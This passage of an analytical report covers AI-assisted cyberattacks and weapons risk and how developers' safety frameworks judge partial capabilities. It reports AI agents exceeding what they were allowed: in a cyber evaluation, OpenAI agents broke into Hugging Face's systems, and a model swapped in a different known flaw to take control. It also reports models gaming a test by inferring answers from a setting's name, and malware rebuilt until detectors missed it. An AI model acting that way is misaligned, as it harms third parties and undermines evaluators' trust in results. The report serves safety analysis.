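| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help with preparation and used the model much less for work inside a victim's network. This is consistent with people taking a partial result from the model and finishing it themselves, but it doesn't show that they did. Anthropic can see that an account asked for malware, but often can't see whether anyone used it or whether it worked. Some of the accounts may belong to people who never got into a network. Guru and colleagues also picked accounts they had enough detail on, so the shares may not hold for all attackers.

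They ranked the accounts by a risk score that adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential harm. Multiplying these factors would give zero whenever one was missing, so a person with working malware but no known victim would seem harmless. They accept that this means the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

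By 2026, criminals and activists were also using GTG-1002's operating model. In the cases Anthropic published in September, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Many also built in a test of whether a result was good, so that neither they nor the model had to judge by eye.

One Russian-speaking criminal had AI agents' findings retested to confirm that the access worked before they went into a report. People linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters tested every stolen key or password before using or selling it. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, had some agents vet findings from other AI models. The activist also had Claude build a practice environment for debugging an attack on an undocumented flaw, and the attack then worked on at least four websites. At least 14 of the 42 organisations the activist tracked suffered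 an internal breach.

A Russian espionage group went further and automated the repair of its malware. Its AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected the malware, then changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Another run of the model finished what an earlier run had left incomplete, and the human operators stepped in mainly to refine the workflow.

Anthropic observes that some of these operators may not have understood the networks they were attacking, because they set a general goal and left the details to the model. This weakens the common assumption that whoever completes a model's unfinished work must have the skill the model lacks. When results are easy to test, a person can keep the successes and discard the failures without knowing why either happened. This method can still fail, as when the same Russian-speaking criminal tried more than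 a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model without success.

In May 2026, Google reported a case in which a criminal group's implementation errors probably interfered with the use of its exploit. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used AI to find a flaw in a popular system administration tool and to write an exploit for it. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker did not yet know about it. The exploit got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, and the group planned to use it on many victims at once.

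Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) adds that the exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid user's login details, which criminals can often buy. Google's analysts inferred the model's involvement partly from a made-up severity score in the code. The score didn't impair the exploit, but its presence suggests that nobody had checked the code carefully.

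It isn't clear what stopped the attack. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the company's early discovery may have prevented it. If it did, the group might have needed no more than a few days to fix the errors. The case therefore supports neither the claim that faulty AI exploits are harmless nor the claim that criminals can readily fix them.

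### Aum Shinrikyo and tacit knowledge

The best-known cases of groups that failed despite already having a lot to work with are weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is an especially useful example because it tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, 1999, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Its biological programme failed, although the subtitle of NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it the most extensive that any non-state group has run.

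The fullest account comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on several years of research, including long interviews with key members of the cult, some of them in prison or awaiting execution. A second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added analysis of the cult's difficulties in making its weapons.

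Danzig's explanation is that the biological and chemical weapons required different kinds of skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained person can follow a chemical recipe. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws the same distinction when she argues that written instructions can't convey tacit knowledge.

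The comparison is persuasive because both programmes had the same money, motives and leadership. But different specialists ran the chemical and biological work, so the outcome could reflect the skill of two small teams as much as the nature of the two fields. Much of the evidence also comes from people recalling events fifteen or more years later, and some of them may have had reasons to play down what they did.

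The bibliography *CBRN Annotated Bib* notes that both sides of the dispute over terrorist weapons cite Aum's case. Sceptics stress the cult's difficulties, while others stress that it did carry out a chemical attack. In the years after the attack, several American politicians and scholars wrongly predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. They should not have treated success with one weapon as evidence about others, given Aum's own record with biological weapons.

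The Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk is a stronger test of how much documents help, because it had protocols, samples and state support. Its staff must have known that production was failing, but they couldn't tell why until experienced colleagues came to help. An AI model that supplied the same protocols would not have helped them find the cause.

### Finding a fault and finding its cause

These cases differ in how quickly the finisher learned that something was wrong, and in whether they could then work out the cause.

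| Case | How the finisher could spot a fault | Could they find the cause? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's code repairs (2025) | Running tests and reading the code | Yes, with the accepted solution to compare | Estimated 42 minutes, against 78 from scratch |
| GTG-1002 | Trying passwords and reviewing findings | Often unnecessary, since they could discard false findings | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
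| GTG-10007's exploit workshop | Running the exploit on a laboratory copy | The model kept revising until the exploit worked | More than a dozen possible new flaws in a month |
| Criminal exploit found by Google | Running it on a private copy | Unknown | Errors remained, and Google found the exploit before the planned attack |
| Stepnogorsk | Attempting production | Only with help from experienced staff | Production after five years |
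| Aum's biological programme | Attempting production and use | Apparently not | Failure |

The cause of a fault matters less when the finisher can test the result quickly and privately. They can discard a bad result and get another in a few minutes for a few dollars. In the earlier formula, c is then so small that the help is worth having even when u is low. In the biological cases, c was months of work, and finishers learned little from a failure about what to change.

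AI could change this by helping with diagnosis. Someone who notices that a culture looks wrong can describe it to a model and get a list of likely causes, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts in this way. The advice would probably have helped the staff at Stepnogorsk, who could have tried each suggestion competently, more than it would have helped Aum's biologists. If Danzig is right about the hands-on feel, someone who lacks it may not notice the detail that matters, and so couldn't describe it to the model.

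People with that skill are already using these models. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of biological research that could contribute to weapons. All five involved working scientists, and the company does not accuse them of intending harm. In one case, a researcher planning experiments on a dangerous influenza virus exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical and the uplift limited. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design.

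These scientists could judge a plan and try it in a laboratory, which neither the novices in the trial nor, apparently, Aum's biologists could do well. A gap in a model's answer would therefore hinder them less. However, Anthropic's evidence covers only the conversation. The influenza research appeared to be at an early stage, and Anthropic could only infer from the researcher's data that the group probably had physical samples of the virus.

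## How developers and evaluators turn partial results into decisions

Before releasing a model, a developer has to choose safeguards without knowing whether anyone will finish the harmful tasks the model only partly completed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic define levels of dangerous ability in advance and require stronger safeguards at higher levels. An unfinished exploit or a plan with gaps may be evidence that a model has reached a level, evidence that it hasn't, or a reason to test further.

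### Exploit pieces without a working chain

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities and has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if it can write working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended, important systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

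OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes VulnLMP, a test that helped decide the rating of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the model the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and let it work for days on many lines of attack at once. Graders treated a crash only as a lead. For more credit, the model had to supply an attack they could reproduce, with verified proof of damage or of a controlled primitive.

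Sol reproduced crashes, worked out their causes and in some cases gained controlled primitives. With one memory flaw, it reached a controlled primitive where GPT-5.5 had only managed a crash. But it never produced a full working chain on its own. OpenAI counted these results as evidence for rating Sol High and against rating it Critical, the top level, and the missing chain helped keep it below that level.

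OpenAI found that Sol searched widely enough but lacked judgement about which leads deserved long work and how to turn crashes into exploit primitives. An experienced exploit developer has that judgement, so the test gives little reassurance about what such a person could do with the model. In August, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers had used a variant of the model to find two unknown flaws in V8, which an attacker could have chained to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox. The case is consistent with the July rating, because the Critical level covers only what a model does without human intervention. But it shows that a model rated below Critical can take an expert much further than the model gets alone.

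Some of Sol's attacks on real systems also succeeded outright. It solved 19 of 197 challenges in FrontierCyber, a set of tests that Irregular runs on current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points out that each solved challenge is a compromise of a commonly used system. Sol fell short of Critical because it failed against the hardest targets.

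### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, four weeks after the Sol card, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It cited a few days of preliminary evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for stronger safeguards during training, the preliminary evidence and a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

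OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning. The main evidence, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), comes from two tests in which experts monitored the model for safety and checked its results but could not suggest ideas or steer it. In the operating system test, Astra found previously unknown flaws and built a working exploit within 12 hours. In the browser test, it found previously unknown flaws and got its own code running outside the sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

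If the experts had stopped after 29 hours, they would have had a partial result, an exploit for a weakened browser. Sol also produced partial results, in the form of controlled primitives, but never finished the chain. Evaluators could not have told from the type of result alone which model was closer to a complete attack, but they could find out by letting the model continue.

The rating still required judgement. The definition requires exploits against "many" hardened systems, and the card describes one browser and one operating system in detail. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest group. In one of Astra's successes, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. Someone who read "hardened" strictly could have argued for leaving Astra at High.

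OpenAI also retired VulnLMP, the test on which Sol had fallen short, so there is no published comparison of the two models on it. Part of the apparent jump could come from the new test, in which Astra could direct up to 64 helper agents. But both models took another new test, on breaking out of the kinds of software that OpenAI uses internally. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one, so most of the improvement is probably real.

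OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite the Critical rating because it believed the new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

### Alert thresholds and the distance to danger

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards, and sets alert thresholds below them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company looks more closely and prepares a response before a later model reaches the critical level. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the critical capability level.

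The gap between the two thresholds has to cover the progress that models can make before the company tests again and has safeguards ready. If the measure is the length of task a model can complete, and that length doubles every d months, the alert threshold should be at most

A = C / 2^((t + s)/d)

where C is the critical level, t is the number of months between tests and s is the number of months needed to prepare safeguards. Suppose the critical level is 64 hours, the length doubles every four months, tests happen every four months and safeguards take two months. The alert threshold should then be about 23 hours. If progress speeds up so that the length doubles every two months, the threshold has to fall to 8 hours. A company that kept it at 23 hours could have as little as three months' warning when it needed six.

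This calculation requires a measure with evenly spaced units, so in 2024 METR proposed scoring models by task length. METR has since published time horizons for many models, and developers sometimes use the idea too. The Astra card, for example, gives the length of the mathematics competition problems that the model solves half the time without writing out its reasoning.

However, Astra's cyber rating was not based on a time horizon. In the Sol card, OpenAI listed ExploitBench, which has sixteen marks for partial progress, as informational, with no High or Critical threshold. The graded score showed that models were improving, but OpenAI had not said in advance what score would lead it to act.

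Another difficulty is that a graded test can't show how much further models have to go once they have nearly completed it. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, and OpenAI retired them. Astra then got its perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, though recall of old flaws may have helped. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control.

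Other measures don't rise steadily enough to forecast from. To look for signs of Critical biological ability, OpenAI asked models to pick the one protein in each group of five that would bind to its target. It set the threshold at 30% because errors compound across the steps of a biological project. GPT-5.4 scored 3.5%, GPT-5.5 0.4%, Sol 7.6% and Astra 0%. OpenAI has dropped the test, partly because some development versions of Astra inferred from a setting's name that each group had only one right answer.

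### Which failures more effort would fix

METR also proposed in 2024 that evaluators sort a model's failures by cause. If a little more elicitation would fix a failure, as with a refusal or a broken tool, evaluators should assume the model can do the task. They should treat a failure as a sign of a real limit only if more elicitation would probably not fix it.

OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests. The table shows Astra's results on the four tests for the High level, which OpenAI defines as meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. The thresholds come from human experts' scores.

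| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The result of the tacit knowledge test depended on how refusals were counted. Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Counting every refusal as a success gives an upper limit, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. If it had answered them as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold. On the published protocols, Astra stayed below the threshold whether or not refusals counted as successes, which suggests a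 real limit. Because three of the four results were above their thresholds, OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, but says that laboratory trials with people might change that conclusion.

Other failures are harder to classify. In July, Sol solved 4 of the 67 hard FrontierCyber challenges it attempted, or 6%. By September, Irregular was reporting 17% for Sol on a later version of the test. The set of challenges had changed, and perhaps the software around the model had too. If better elicitation caused part of the rise, some of the failures OpenAI saw before releasing Sol were fixable.

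A small budget can cause the same problem in biology. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 had one million tokens, worth about $50, to design RNA sequences. The people it competed against could spend two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the $150 to $250 an hour such specialists can earn. Anthropic could repeat the test with several times as many tokens to check whether the model's shortfall is a real limit.

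### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic applies safeguards at the lower threshold without waiting for proof. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help covered by the threshold then in force, so it released the model with the matching safeguards. It has treated later models as CB-1, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which have the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. These safeguards apply even if no novice has completed a weapon or a full laboratory procedure.

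At the higher threshold, critical failures in plans, and errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch, are evidence that the model cannot replace a specialist and so has not crossed it. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

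Whether these two statements are consistent depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, an earlier version described CB-2 in terms of assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The revised version asks whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the two wordings treat partial help differently. A model that saved an expert team months of work and left several gaps could have met the earlier description, while under the new one the gaps are grounds for saying it falls short. The description of Mythos 5 fits the earlier wording quite well. Anthropic may still be right that the model could not replace the specialists, but judging it to be below CB-2 doesn't show that it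 gives experts little help.

### Acting too early and waiting too long

A developer who sees a worrying partial result can make either of two mistakes. It can add costly safeguards against a danger that isn't there, or it can wait for a complete attack and protect people too late. Acting is worthwhile if

q × L > K

where q is the chance that the partial result signals a real danger, L is the harm that acting now would prevent if the danger is real, and K is the cost of acting. If a safeguard costs $20 million and acting early would prevent $1 billion of harm, it is worth adding when the chance of real danger is above 2%. At that level of risk, 49 of every 50 alarms would be false, and the safeguard would still pay for itself on average.

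Acting on partial results also burdens people who did nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Security staff who need the model to find flaws are affected most. OpenAI reduces this burden by giving vetted defenders versions with fewer restrictions, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained to refuse fewer security requests and to do better on some tasks.

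Delays are also expensive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models and put off early training of its next model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", but he described the six-week delay as a proactive step and said no specific risk had prompted it. The case therefore shows what a pause costs, but not how often partial results cause unnecessary ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 19 November, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*. A company can later make up some of what it loses in a delay of weeks, but it cannot undo an attack.

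The Hugging Face incident shows how waiting can fail. OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved as Critical. It believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, so the harm came partly from running the models internally without them. A rating that takes effect only at release would have come too late. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

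The August response to Astra was a reasonable compromise between the two mistakes. OpenAI took reversible steps on preliminary evidence, such as pausing some internal work and tightening access, but waited for complete exploits before assigning the formal rating. This gave the company 25 days to prepare safeguards that it would otherwise have started on 1 September. The approach works only if the early evidence arrives before the model is widely used. OpenAI controlled that timing because Astra was still in development.

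Staff learn little from an alarm that sounds for every model. After scores on its hacking tests rose during 2025, OpenAI decided to plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. That caution proved justified in February 2026, when the company first treated a model as High in that category. In biology, though, both Sol and Astra passed three of the four High tests, and OpenAI thinks two of those tests may be saturated. It is introducing new biology tests for the Critical level, but says their thresholds, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, are difficult to set.

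Evaluators can avoid false alarms by comparing a new model with the one before it. Irregular noted that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that Sol found, and concluded that Sol had not crossed a new threshold. The comparison shows what a release adds to the help that attackers can already get. But if evaluators compare each model only with its predecessor, they could miss a large increase that builds up through small ones. They also need a fixed baseline, such as what a skilled person can do without AI.
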